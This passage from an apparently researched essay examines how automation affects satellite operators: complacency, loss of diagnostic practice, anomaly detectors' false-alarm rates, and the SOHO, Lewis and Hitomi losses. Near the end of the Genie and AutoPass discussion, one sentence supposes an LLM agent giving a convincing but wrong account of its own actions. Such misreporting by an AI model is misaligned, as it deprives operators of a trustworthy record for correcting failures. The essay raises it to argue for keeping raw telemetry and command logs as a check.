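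Satellite control centres solved part of this problem long ago with automatic limit checks, but these miss slow changes that never cross a limit. If the battery voltage in the example had been falling for six weeks, that would suggest wear rather than yesterday's commands as the cause, and an attentive operator would already know about the decline. The telemetry archive still holds the trend, so inattention mainly delays the diagnosis, provided that somebody thinks to look.

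People can also become complacent, checking a system less than they should because it has worked well for so long. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), an experiment with simulated air traffic control, gave people one layer of help that highlighted possible conflicts and a second that resolved them. They were worse at noticing failures of the second layer when the highlighting also failed, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. A control centre could have the same problem if it fed an anomaly detector's output to a diagnostic assistant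 and treated the two as independent checks.

But trust in automation is not always harmful. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, people caught more of the conflicts that the software had missed after their trust had risen above their own average. In an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had made people slower. Less surprisingly, tired participants in the newer study resolved fewer of the missed conflicts.

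Boredom may affect what people understand as well as what they notice. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews experiments in which people whose thoughts drifted while reading understood less of the text. Similarly, an operator could see every value on a screen but miss what the values mean together.

Heinrich and colleagues suggest that shift work and disrupted body clocks may worsen satellite operators' tendency to accept the automation's output too readily. They suggest the same for social loafing, where people make less effort because they assume a colleague will do the job. They raise this as a concern to investigate, and call for research on boredom and complacency in satellite operations because so little exists.

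### Filtered cases

Diagnosis can also become harder without anybody getting worse at it. Imagine a control centre with 100 faults a year, 90 of them familiar. Its staff correctly diagnose 98% of the familiar faults and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, for an overall success rate of about 94%. If software takes over all the familiar faults, the staff still diagnose 60% of the unfamiliar ones, but those are now the only faults they handle, so their overall success rate drops to 60%.

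A falling success rate after automation therefore does not show that operators have lost skill. Practice can also achieve only so much, because rehearsing familiar faults keeps people good at the cases the software already handles, and Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Written procedures do not cover unknown faults either. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

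Automation can also make the remaining cases harder to diagnose by hiding them while they are still easy. A controller that compensates for a developing fault keeps the measurements steady, so that, as Bainbridge warned, the trend may not become apparent until it is beyond control. Suppose a satellite's power system makes up for a weakening solar panel by drawing more from the others. The battery voltage stays normal for months, then falls when the other panels can no longer make up the shortfall. The operator sees a sudden failure and first looks for a sudden cause, such as last night's commands, rather than a panel that has been weakening for months.

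### An experiment with real satellite hardware

None of the experiments described so far tested satellite operators. MITRE's *Human Factors for Space Operators* (2025) observes that discussions of human factors in commercial spaceflight quickly turn to the people on board, and argues for more attention to operators on the ground. Even research on people in space is limited. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, which reports an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, notes that researchers had studied the choice of automation in aviation and medicine but not extensively in space.

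The closest study is *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018), conducted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with four men and four women whose average age was 23. Each participant used a keyboard to steer two small experimental satellites, called SPHERES, around a two-metre square of floor for two minutes, trying to keep them from hitting each other, the boundary or simulated debris. Participants could hear the satellites moving but saw them only on a screen.

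Everyone did this twice, once after three nights with nine hours in bed and once after three nights with about four. Half of the trials used a basic display. In the other half, the display also had aids to situation awareness, including the satellites' projected positions and warnings when something came too close.

The task was so hard that only 12 of 184 trials ended without a collision or a boundary crossing. Sleep had no significant overall effect on performance, but the order of the sessions did. In the second session, people who had been rested for the first and were now tired survived for about 56 seconds on average, while those who had been tired and were now rested survived for about 43 seconds. The improved display also helped the first group judge the satellites' motion, but it did not significantly help the second group.

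Schneider and colleagues infer that sleep matters most while people are learning, because rested learners form a better mental model of the task and can use it even when tired. This is plausible and fits earlier research on sleep and memory. The experiment supports it only weakly, because different people did the two orders, and with eight participants, one or two who were naturally good at the task could have produced the gap. It also tested novices at steering, with no automation to supervise or fault to diagnose. If the finding holds up, it is more relevant to when operators should be trained than to how automation affects them.

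### What automation does for diagnosis

ESA suggests that for its highly trained controllers, "over-experience" might be a greater threat than lost practice, because overconfidence lets attention drift. Experience can also lead operators to consider too few causes. If the last ten drops in voltage all came from the same heater, an experienced operator may blame the heater for the eleventh without checking the charging current. To counter this, ESA requires operators to follow detailed procedures and checklists rigorously. That should help with known faults, but Bainbridge's objection about unknown ones still applies. ESA gives no data on how often overconfidence has caused problems.

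Automation can also remove some possible causes of a failure. In the traditional process that Poole and colleagues describe, one member of the team writes the commands for a manoeuvre, several others review them and the operator sends them at the next contact. They expect automation to eliminate incomplete commands and the need to check for unsafe ones before sending. If so, an operator facing a low battery voltage could spend less time considering whether a colleague had made a mistake. The Aerospace Corporation is more cautious and argues that automation moves human error from the operator to the designers, maintainers and supervisors. An error in a script is rarer than a typing mistake, but it recurs on every pass until somebody finds it.

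Reduced fatigue is a clearer benefit. Lights-out operation removes most night shifts and some of the tiredness that worries Heinrich and colleagues, although an engineer woken by an alert may be in a worse state than one already on shift. Evidence from railway signalling suggests that automation can also reduce workload during disruptions. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports that perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

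The most serious doubt about applying Bainbridge's argument to satellites is that the routine work may never have taught diagnosis. She says people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and getting feedback. The operators whom Fox and colleagues watched in Colorado had little chance to do this, because engineers wrote the sequences and reviewed the results. Automating this work takes away some of their familiarity with normal telemetry, which helps them spot anomalies, but it can hardly take away a diagnostic skill that the job did not use. The POES operators, who work with far more automation, spend part of their time tracking down faults.

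Bainbridge's argument fits the engineers better because they learn by diagnosing faults, mostly moderately difficult ones. Limit checks and scripted passes leave those faults to the engineers, but diagnostic software would take them over, and the engineers would lose that practice.

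## How does the automation itself fail?

The software that runs a satellite can fail while the satellite is healthy. An operator who supervises the software must therefore understand two systems, and the software's failures are often less familiar than the satellite's.

### Genie and the SAMPEX passes

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed Genie, a program meant to run satellite passes unattended, and introduced it in 1994 for SAMPEX, a small science satellite. Goddard hoped to eliminate the night shift first and then the weekend shifts. In *Alternative Approaches to Mission Control Automation at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center*, Cooter, Davis and colleagues describe Genie as an expert system. Its pass scripts laid out an operator's tasks as a kind of flowchart, with decisions and time limits, while other rules monitored the satellite in the background.

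Researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology observed SAMPEX passes in February 1996 and June 1997. One researcher took notes during every pass and afterwards asked the operators to explain what had gone wrong. *Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations* (Mitchell, 1999) reports on 37 passes. Operators declined to use Genie on seven of them because of limitations they saw in it, used it as an adviser on 11 and ran it fully automatically on 19.

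The first study covered 19 of the 37 passes, in a mixture of these modes, and a person had to intervene in all 19. NASA found this so shocking that it had the study repeated. By then the operators had more than another year of experience with Genie, but the results were much the same. Nineteen passes is a small sample, and a program that succeeded 15% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing on all of them. Even a 15% success rate would be too low for lights-out operation, since somebody would have to come in for most passes.

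Mitchell sorted the problems into seven categories and drew design lessons from them. She names the categories but doesn't define them, so the examples in this table are illustrations, not cases from the study.

| Category | Illustration | Design lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Links between the automation and the control system | The program loses its connection to the software that sends commands | Make the automation robust |
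| Automation anomalies | The program skips a step and nobody can see why | Let staff inspect and easily change its rules |
| Automation capabilities | The pass includes a task that the program cannot do | Make the automation robust |
| Automation flexibility | Contact starts two minutes late and the script cannot adjust | Follow standard software engineering practice |
| Recovery from operator error | Somebody enters a wrong value and the program cannot go back | Help operators to correct wrong input |
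| Environmental limitations | The computer running the program has no disk space left | Follow standard software engineering practice |
| Task coordination | The operator and the program each assume that the other will do a task | Make the automation easy to test |

All seven problems concern the program, the computers around it or the people working with it, not the satellite itself. Operators also needed to know the program for the seven passes without Genie, because they had to recognise in advance that a pass might be beyond it.

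Mitchell concluded that Genie's structure made it unreliable and brittle. Her group had some interest in that conclusion because it was developing a rival system, AutoPass. Cooter and colleagues give a more favourable account of Genie. Using it, the Gamma Ray Observatory reduced its operations staff from 22 to 7, and the X-ray telescope RXTE reduced its staff from 15 to 7. But these results come from interviews with flight teams, which do not show how often somebody had to intervene to save a pass.

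Both accounts may be right, because the Gamma Ray Observatory had conditions that favoured automation. The software's developers worked next to the operators for two years to write the rules, and people still planned the mission and sent the stored command schedules. Automation also succeeded on other Goddard missions because its tasks were easy. Landsat 7's unattended shifts involved no commanding. IMAGE had no propulsion system and could tolerate losing some data.

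Terra, an Earth-observation satellite with four instruments, needed far more detailed planning. A year before launch, the team realised that the satellite's highly automated ground system would not work and had to find a replacement quickly. Terra then needed four operators around the clock.

### How a detector learns what is normal

When a script like Genie's fails, someone can in principle find the rule that was wrong or missing. A machine-learning anomaly detector has no written rule for what counts as normal, because it learns this from past telemetry.

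Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, describe a typical design, an autoencoder. It works as follows:

1. The program takes 64 successive readings from every telemetry channel. At one reading every 30 seconds, that is about half an hour of data.
2. A neural network compresses them into 16 numbers, then tries to rebuild the original readings from those numbers alone.
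3. Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds ordinary telemetry well. Sixteen numbers cannot hold every detail, so the network comes to rely on patterns that recur, such as a temperature that rises whenever a certain current does.
4. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the real readings, x, and the rebuilt ones, x̂. For N readings, that is s = (1/N) Σ(x − x̂)².
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

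The anomaly score measures how much the telemetry differs from the training data, which is only a proxy for whether something has broken. The system therefore raises false alarms when behaviour is unusual but harmless, and misses faults that look ordinary. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more faults go undetected.

### Results on real telemetry

The main public test for these programs is a dataset of telemetry from three ESA missions, two of which serve as the benchmark. Experts have marked the anomalies in the data. *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2026), which presents the dataset, concludes that widely used detectors are not yet suitable for effective deployment, even after adaptation.

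The benchmark scores whole events instead of single readings. A detector gets credit for an event if it flags at least one moment of it, so it gets full credit for a three-day fault even if it raised the alarm only in the last hour. Recall (R) is the share of real events that the detector finds. Precision (P) is the share of its alarms that match a real event, and the benchmark marks it down for detectors that flag a lot of normal telemetry. A single score combines them:

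F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

This formula gives precision more weight than recall because, according to *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026), false alarms can trigger unnecessary interventions and use up limited resources.

The table compares the detector by Alcarria and colleagues with two of the detectors tested in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026). One, the Elliptic Envelope, is a statistical method that flags readings far from the centre of the normal data. The other, the graph attention network, is a neural network that learns from labelled anomalies which channels to compare.

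| Detector | Telemetry | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Mission 1 | 0.85 | 0.41 | Alcarria and colleagues |
| Clustering method | Mission 2 | 0.72 | 0.62 | Alcarria and colleagues |
| Elliptic Envelope | Mission 1, all channels | 0.007 | 0.46 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Elliptic Envelope | Mission 2, 11 channels | 1.00 | 0.07 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Graph attention network | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.84 | 0.01 | Nguyen and colleagues |
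| Graph attention network | Mission 1, all channels | 0.83 | 0.63 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Graph attention network | Mission 2, all channels | 0.15 | 0.62 | Nguyen and colleagues |

The same method can fail in opposite ways on different satellites. On all of Mission 1's channels, the Elliptic Envelope raised about 145 alarms for each one that matched a real event. On 11 channels of Mission 2, it raised no false alarms but missed 93% of the events. An operator who had learned to distrust its alarms on the first satellite could not assume, on the second, that no alarm meant no event.

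Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.90 for the graph attention network when its recall was 0.01, but accuracy as they define it can never exceed recall. They may therefore have calculated the network's scores by counting single readings, which would make them hard to compare with the other detectors' scores. Comparing the network's own scores with one another still shows how much its performance depended on the satellite and on the channels it received.

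A good overall score can also hide a weakness. The two methods by Alcarria and colleagues have almost identical F0.5 scores, 0.700 and 0.698, but the one for Mission 1 misses about six events in ten and the one for Mission 2 about four in ten. Alcarria and colleagues call the cautious behaviour on Mission 1 operationally desirable because it spares operators unnecessary work. That is reasonable if limit checks or people catch most of the missed events, but it would be dangerous if the control centre had come to rely on the detector alone.

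These scores are still a large improvement on the original benchmark, where the best models using all channels reached only 0.061 on Mission 1 and 0.241 on Mission 2. Detectors that learned from labelled faults scored higher still on selected channels, at 0.786 and 0.949. Alcarria and colleagues caution that their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the earlier models trained on the first half of each mission and were tested on the second, whereas theirs retrains every month. They also chose a different method for each mission after analysing its complete record, which a team with a new satellite could not do.

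### Unusual events that are not faults

Some alarms count as correct under the benchmark but do not indicate a fault. Resets, calibrations and other rare events can look abnormal in a satellite's telemetry. Commands from the ground can also change many readings abruptly, so a detector without access to the command schedule may flag the effects of an ordinary command.

*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes a public ESA competition on Mission 1 data. Entrants had to find every sufficiently unusual event, whether or not it was a fault. Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare normal events, so even in a perfect entry, 40% of alarms would have been for harmless events. Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare normal events, so under the same rule a perfect detector would flag about 20 harmless events for every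 anomaly.

An operator can quickly dismiss many of these alerts if the pass plan shows that a calibration was due. This is harder when the onboard software started the event itself, because the operator must first find the record of what the software did.

### Ageing hardware and faults the detector has never seen

A satellite's batteries, solar panels and bearings wear out, so a detector trained when the satellite was new may raise more and more false alarms as normal behaviour drifts away from the training data. Alcarria and colleagues retrain their detector every month on the previous month's data, so it adapts as the satellite changes and can start work in a mission's second month.

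But retraining can also make the detector treat a slow fault as normal. If a solar panel loses 1% of its output a month, each month looks much like the last, and by the end of the year the detector doesn't flag a total loss of more than a tenth. Alcarria and colleagues limit changes in the detector's threshold to 5% a month, which prevents sudden jumps but could still let the threshold rise by about 80% in a year. Keeping an old copy of the detector would help, because a slow change would show up as a growing gap between the old detector's scores and the current one's.

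A fleet has a similar problem even without ageing. Planet Labs' *How to Effectively Operate 100s of Satellites* (2022) lists among the company's difficulties that new builds of its satellites have different performance values and that staff must evaluate each alert message. A reading that is normal for one build may look like a fault on the next, or the reverse.

The two main kinds of detector respond differently to faults that are absent from their training data. An autoencoder trains on normal telemetry and needs no examples of faults, so it can flag a new one if the readings look strange enough. A detector trained on labelled faults is better at recognising those faults, but may miss one with a different pattern. Allegrini and Pompei's competition entry learned characteristic shapes from past anomalies. It came first on the public part of the test data, with a score of 0.931, and third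 on the hidden part, with 0.853. A version that did worse on the public part later scored 0.90 on the hidden part, so the public results were an unreliable guide to which version would do best on new data.

Testing on artificial faults is even less informative. Capelli and colleagues obtained nearly perfect results with reaction wheels, but they tested on five mathematical disturbances, including added noise, a constant offset, a spike and a step, none lasting longer than a window of 16 samples. A bearing that wears out over months might look like none of these. The results show that the detector reacts to abrupt changes, which is useful, but a control centre would also need to know how it reacts to gradual ones.

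### Two real faults in 100,000 windows

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because faults are rare. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 windows of telemetry a day and only two contain real faults. If it detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal windows, the limit Capelli and colleagues set for their detector, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day and about two correct ones.

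- True alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day
- False alarms: 99,998 × 0.001 = about 100 a day

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before an alarm, the odds that a given window contains a fault are 1 to 49,999. An alarm is 950 times as likely with a fault as without one, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 53. The odds remain low despite this strong evidence because faults are so rare.

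Even if the detector caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise only about one false alarm per 53,000 normal windows.

Test data can hide this problem because they contain far more anomalies than a healthy satellite produces. Allegrini and Pompei say that 1.8% of the competition data are anomalous. If 1.8% of windows contained faults, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure even though nearly every alarm on a quiet satellite would be false.

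### What this does to trust, and how grouping helps

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a day's 102 alarms take eight and a half hours, more than a full shift. After a month, the operator has seen about 3,000 false alarms and 57 real ones. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time, so ignoring the detector would come to seem sensible. The on-call engineers for the POES weather satellites similarly stopped reading most of their text messages.

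Alarms can also come too fast for anybody to check. Control Global's *Situation Critical* reports that during an accident at the Pembroke oil refinery in Britain, an overwhelmed operator received 20 to 30 alarms a minute and failed to respond to one about the level in a drum. The detector in the earlier example raises an alarm only about every 14 minutes, so the operator has time to look at each one but has learned to expect to find nothing wrong.

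Control centres can reduce the number of alarms by grouping those that occur close together. Alcarria and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart into one event, a limit based on advice from satellite operations centres. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* merges only events less than 60 seconds apart.

How well grouping works depends on when the false alarms occur:

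- **In bursts.** Suppose the 100 false alarms come from five disturbances, such as manoeuvres unlike any in the training data. Grouping leaves five false alarms and about two real ones, so more than a quarter are real and each is worth investigating.
- **At random, on one satellite.** The 60-second rule still leaves about 95 alarms. With the six-hour rule, a gap long enough to end the group almost never occurs, so the operator sees one alarm that never stops. A real fault could begin in the middle of it without producing a new alert.
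- **At random, across 100 satellites.** Each satellite has about one alarm a day. Grouping each satellite's alarms under the six-hour rule still leaves about 80 a day across the fleet.

Alcarria and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms do come in bursts in practice. On Mission 2, their detector flagged about 20% of normal readings, or nearly five hours a day, yet its precision for whole events was 0.72. Both figures would make sense if long runs of flagged readings merged into a few events. The list of alarms would then be short, but an alarm would be active for much of the time when nothing was wrong.

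Grouping can also hide a fault that occurs soon after another alarm. If a harmless calibration triggers an alarm at noon and a heater fails at three, the six-hour rule puts both in one event. An operator who has identified the calibration may close the event without noticing the heater failure. A display that lists the channels involved, and adds new ones as they appear, would reduce this risk.

### Is it the satellite or the automation?

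The operator's first duty is still to confirm that the satellite is safe, using readings that do not pass through the suspect software. Simple limit checks can monitor power, pointing and temperature even if the anomaly detector has failed.

If a scripted pass has gone wrong, counting commands is a good way to start. Mitchell describes how AutoPass compared the number of commands sent with the number that the satellite had received, and began troubleshooting if they differed. An operator can extend the comparison to the whole path of a command. Suppose the plan for a pass contains 12 commands:

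1. If the software has sent only nine, it has stopped or skipped something, and the fault is probably in the automation.
2. If it has sent 12 and the satellite has received nine, the fault lies somewhere between them, in the ground station, the radio link or the satellite's receiver.
3. If the satellite has received all 12 but a heater that should be off is still on, either the heater's switch has failed or one of the commands was wrong.

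When a detector raises an alarm, the operator can compare the raw readings with those from the same point in earlier orbits. If they look the same and only the anomaly score has changed, the detector is the more likely cause, although it may have picked up a relation between channels that is hard to see by eye. The operator can also check when the alarm first appeared. An alarm that starts just after somebody retrained the detector or updated the ground software probably comes from that change, while one that starts as the satellite enters the Earth's shadow is more likely to have a physical cause.

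The operator of a fleet can check whether other satellites have raised the same alarm. If 30 of them raise it in the same minute, the software they share is a likely cause. A solar storm can also affect many satellites at once. Satellites from the same production batch may share a defect, though it would rarely show up on all of them at once.

Engineers can test the detector directly by replaying old telemetry from a day when they know the satellite was healthy. If the detector now raises alarms that it did not raise at the time, it has changed. Engineers can also replay a past fault to check that the detector still raises an alarm. They need to keep old telemetry and old versions of the detector for these tests, and operators need a simple way to start them without waiting for a specialist.

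A lack of alarms is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the satellite is healthy or that the detector has stopped working. Landsat 7's scripts partly addressed this by monitoring the control centre's hardware and software as well as the telemetry, and paging an operator about problems in either. This monitoring would catch a crashed program but might miss one still running on out-of-date readings. Operators could test the whole chain by regularly feeding in artificial telemetry that should trigger an alarm and checking that the alarm reaches the on-call engineer's phone.

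Finding a fault in the automation does not rule out a fault in the satellite, because one fault can trigger another. Unexpected satellite behavior can create a situation that a script has no rule for, and a faulty script can leave equipment in a state that looks like a breakdown.

Operators who know a satellite well may still be unable to explain what its software has done. Georgia Tech researchers showed eight certified SAMPEX controllers recorded passes, stopping at each unusual event to ask what had happened and why. When the Genie program had been in control, the controllers could rarely work out why it had failed. They did better with AutoPass, which was designed to be easier to inspect. An LLM agent could make failures harder to explain by giving a convincing but wrong account of its actions, so operators would still need the raw telemetry and command log to check that account.

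## What happened when control teams misread a failure?

When an agency loses a satellite, it often appoints a board to find out why. Unlike experiments with students, the board's report can show hour by hour what a real team saw and concluded. Particularly detailed reports exist for three satellites that lost contact with their teams in 1997, 1998 and 2016.

### SOHO: the team switches off a healthy gyroscope

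SOHO, the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory, is a joint ESA and NASA satellite for studying the Sun. Matra Marconi Space built it in Europe, and a contractor, AlliedSignal, operated it from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The control team lost contact with it in the early hours of 25 June 1998. The joint investigation board's report, NASA/ESA (1998), concludes that nothing on the satellite had broken and that all the errors were made on the ground.

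SOHO had three gyroscopes that measured its roll, meaning its rotation about the axis pointing at the Sun. Gyro A controlled roll in safe mode. Gyro B triggered safe mode if the satellite rolled too fast. Gyro C measured roll for the onboard computer during normal thruster manoeuvres.

Gyroscopes wear out, so the flight team stopped them when it didn't need them. If SOHO entered safe mode while Gyro A was stopped, onboard software was supposed to restart it. In February 1997 a member of the flight team changed a command sequence so that it could stop Gyro A, but left out the command that re-enabled the automatic restart. The board attributes this to the person's lack of knowledge of the system. Nobody used the option to stop Gyro A in that sequence until 24 June 1998.

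That evening, an error in another sequence left Gyro B on a setting that made its readings 20 times too high. At 7:16 p.m. the false readings triggered fault detection, which put SOHO into safe mode. The team corrected the setting but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped.

About two hours later they began to bring SOHO back, and at 10:16 p.m. they started switching it to a recovery mode in which the computer steered by Gyro A. A working gyroscope gives a small reading even when the satellite is not turning, so the computer subtracts a known correction, in this case about 0.6 degrees an hour. But Gyro A was stopped and read zero, so subtracting the correction made SOHO appear to be rolling slowly. Over 14 minutes this apparent roll added up to about 0.14 degrees, and the computer fired the thrusters to cancel it. Within 44 seconds SOHO was actually rolling, fast enough for Gyro B to trigger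 safe mode again.

The team now saw two gyroscopes that disagreed. Gyro A showed no roll, while Gyro B showed a roll that kept changing. The manufacturer's engineer and the flight team's manager decided that Gyro B was faulty, and the team turned it off at 11:53 p.m. Gyro B had caused a false alarm earlier that evening, which may have made them more likely to suspect it, although the board does not say so.

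Gyro B was in fact right. The thrusters had been firing and the Sun sensor's readings had been varying while Gyro A stayed at zero, but nobody compared these signs with Gyro A's reading. When the team tried the recovery mode again, the computer fired the same thrusters, this time with no working gyroscope to detect the roll. SOHO rolled faster for about three minutes, until it had tilted more than five degrees away from the Sun. Safe mode came on a third time, but it relied on Gyro A and could not steady the satellite. Telemetry stopped five minutes later.

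The team's own instructions contained the knowledge needed for the diagnosis. Under their script, they were supposed to confirm that Gyro A was spinning and examine three frames of telemetry that SOHO had saved just before entering safe mode, but they did neither. According to the board, checking Gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the loss.

The team lacked time and attention. They had taken work that they used to spread over separate day shifts and compressed it into one continuous sequence, with no extra staff. SOHO's safe mode was designed to last at least 48 hours, but they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. A similar shortcut in March had set off a second safe mode without lasting harm, and the board believes this gave them false confidence. Standard procedure also called for a formal review before anyone declared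 a key component failed, but nobody convened one.

Two specialists who knew the satellite well, one from ESA and one from the manufacturer, were present throughout. The flight team relied heavily on them, but neither could read the language of the command sequences. When the second safe mode began, the manufacturer's engineer was also investigating a discrepancy between two simulators and answering a request from a scientist, and then took part in the wrong decision.

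### How SOHO survived

Automation saved SOHO during the first uncontrolled roll that night. Gyro B detected the problem because it measured the roll independently of the gyroscope that the computer was steering by. Safe mode then stopped the computer from making the problem worse, and the satellite stayed pointed at the Sun, with enough power and at a safe temperature. The second roll began in the same way but lasted several times as long, because the team had turned Gyro B off.

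People saved SOHO the second time. According to *SOHO's Recovery*, an article on the rescue, a team of ESA and Matra Marconi Space experts was in place at ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands within hours of the news. ESA announced in *Recovery of SOHO spacecraft continues successfully as Investigation Board releases final report* (1998) that the work was going well by the end of August. In December, ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) reported that all the instruments were on and collecting high-quality data. SOHO no longer had a spare roll gyroscope, which made any future anomaly riskier.

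The manufacturer's knowledge had also been available on the night of the loss, so expertise alone does not explain the difference. The rescuers had more experts, months to work and no observing schedule to keep. They were also lucky that SOHO circles a point between the Earth and the Sun, far outside the atmosphere, so it was still there to recover after nobody could control it.

### Lewis: nobody is watching when safe mode fails

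NASA's Lewis satellite had no such margin. Built by the American company TRW to test new technology, it was launched on 23 August 1997 into a temporary orbit only 300 kilometres up. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) reports about twelve anomalies in the first four days, of which the operators resolved all but four.

At the first contact, the backup processor was in control and nobody knew why. The launch data might have explained this, but the recorder would not play it back. The factory's test team had often seen a similar problem and knew a workaround, but the operators had little experience with the recorder's failures.

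On 25 August the operators switched back to the main processor. They missed the next contact, and when they regained contact with Lewis it was drifting 28 degrees away from the Sun with 43% of its battery charge gone. They put it into safe mode and watched for four hours, during which it pointed steadily at the Sun and the battery recharged fully. The only crew then went to rest and left Lewis unattended, for nine hours according to one passage of the report and 12 according to others.

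They believed that safe mode would hold for 72 hours without help, because a simulation had shown it doing so for twice that long. But the design had a basic flaw. A solid object spins stably about two of its three main axes and unstably about the middle one, which is why a book thrown spinning into the air may start to tumble. Lewis's safe mode pointed this middle axis at the Sun, and its single gyroscope could not measure rotation about it. The board reconstructs what probably followed:

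1. The thrusters did not push quite equally, and the imbalance gradually spun Lewis about the axis that the gyroscope could not measure.
2. Some of that spin passed into the other axes. The gyroscope detected it there, and the thrusters fired repeatedly to stop it.
3. The processor's rules treated so much firing as a fault, so it shut down the main thrusters and then the backup ones.
4. With nothing controlling it, Lewis went into a flat spin with its solar panels edge-on to the Sun.

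When the spin began, ground stations could have received Lewis's telemetry, but the crew had not returned. By the time they discovered the spin, the battery had lost 72% of its charge, and by the next contact it had lost 82%. Contacts lasted about five minutes. The crew hurriedly prepared three short thruster firings to slow the spin, but they addressed two of the commands incorrectly, and only the first firing worked. Nobody heard from Lewis again, and it burned up a month later.

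TRW had adapted its simulation from one for an earlier satellite, which pointed a stable axis at the Sun and measured rotation about all three axes. The adapted simulation assumed perfectly balanced thrusters. A test with real hardware used the same assumption and ran for only 100 minutes. Engineers on a commercial satellite with a very similar design had noticed the instability and used more than one gyroscope in safe mode. An independent review might have alerted the Lewis team to the problem, but this part of the design never got an adequate one.

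TRW had chosen a single crew to save money, and NASA's managers learned of this only after the loss. In the board's view, any of several anomalies justified declaring an emergency, which would have brought in more people and more ground-station time. The crew did not see how serious the anomalies were. Their emergency training was inadequate, partly because they had no simulator.

### Hitomi: the satellite corrects a rotation that does not exist

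The Japanese space agency JAXA launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi in February 2016, and it broke apart after five weeks. It cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to two separate errors, one in how the satellite worked out where it was pointing and one in its thruster settings.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which respond quickly but drift. It corrected the drift with a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns. After each turn towards a new target, the software estimated the drift again. The estimate jumped too high at first but normally settled quickly as star tracker data came in.

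In the early morning of 26 March, Hitomi turned towards a distant galaxy and passed out of contact before finishing the turn. At about 4:10 a.m. the star tracker locked on to the stars and lost them again, probably because too few bright ones were in view. The drift estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. By the time the star tracker recovered about four minutes later, the software's estimate of where Hitomi was pointing was off by about 1.4 degrees. The designers had set the software to ignore the star tracker if its reading differed from the estimate by more than one degree, because they assumed the star tracker would be at fault. The software therefore kept rejecting the correct measurement.

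Hitomi had been still, but the software calculated that it was rotating and used the reaction wheels to stop the supposed rotation. This set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees an hour. A Sun sensor could have exposed the mistake, but the designers had left it out of the fault detection. Its accurate field of view was narrower than the range of angles Hitomi was allowed to use, and they did not want to interrupt observations by triggering safe mode needlessly. The fault detection instead calculated the Sun's direction from the same wrong estimate.

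Telemetry from three passes over Spain and Australia, between 5:49 and 10:04 a.m., showed the wrong attitude, low power and odd temperatures, but nobody was watching for these signs. JAXA was using its overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, because it had begun to treat Hitomi as ready for routine operation. The project had also considered an automatic alarm for rejected star-tracker data. It decided that people on the ground could watch for rejections instead, but never properly told the operators what to do.

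The second error was in the thruster settings that the team had sent to Hitomi four weeks earlier, after the satellite extended a long boom. An employee of JAXA's support company copied numbers from one software tool into another without knowing that six negative values had to become positive. The employee had used the tools before but was doing this job for the first time. The tools were made for developers and had no manual, and nobody had trained operators to use them. A colleague asked another to run the settings through a simulator but did not make clear that this was needed to check the change, and nobody did it. JAXA did not ask for the results before it ordered the upload.

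By about 10:10 a.m. the reaction wheels had reached their limit and Hitomi had switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Because the table had the wrong signs, commands to slow the rotation sped it up. JAXA calculates that the solar panels would snap off at about 150 degrees a second, or 25 turns a minute. Hitomi broke up at around 10:37 a.m. A month later, JAXA stopped trying to recover it.

The software made the wrong diagnosis that morning, not the operators, who never looked. Its mistake resembled the one SOHO's team had made. In both cases two sensors disagreed, and the correct one was ignored.

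### Aeolus and Starlink 44: a warning that nobody read

ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus and one of SpaceX's first Starlink satellites were due to pass close to each other on 2 September 2019. ESA says it contacted SpaceX on 28 August and learned within a day that the company had no plans to act (ESA, 2019). According to a SpaceX statement printed in SpacePolicyOnline.com's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, the estimated chance of a collision at that point was 1 in 50,000. This was well below the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000.

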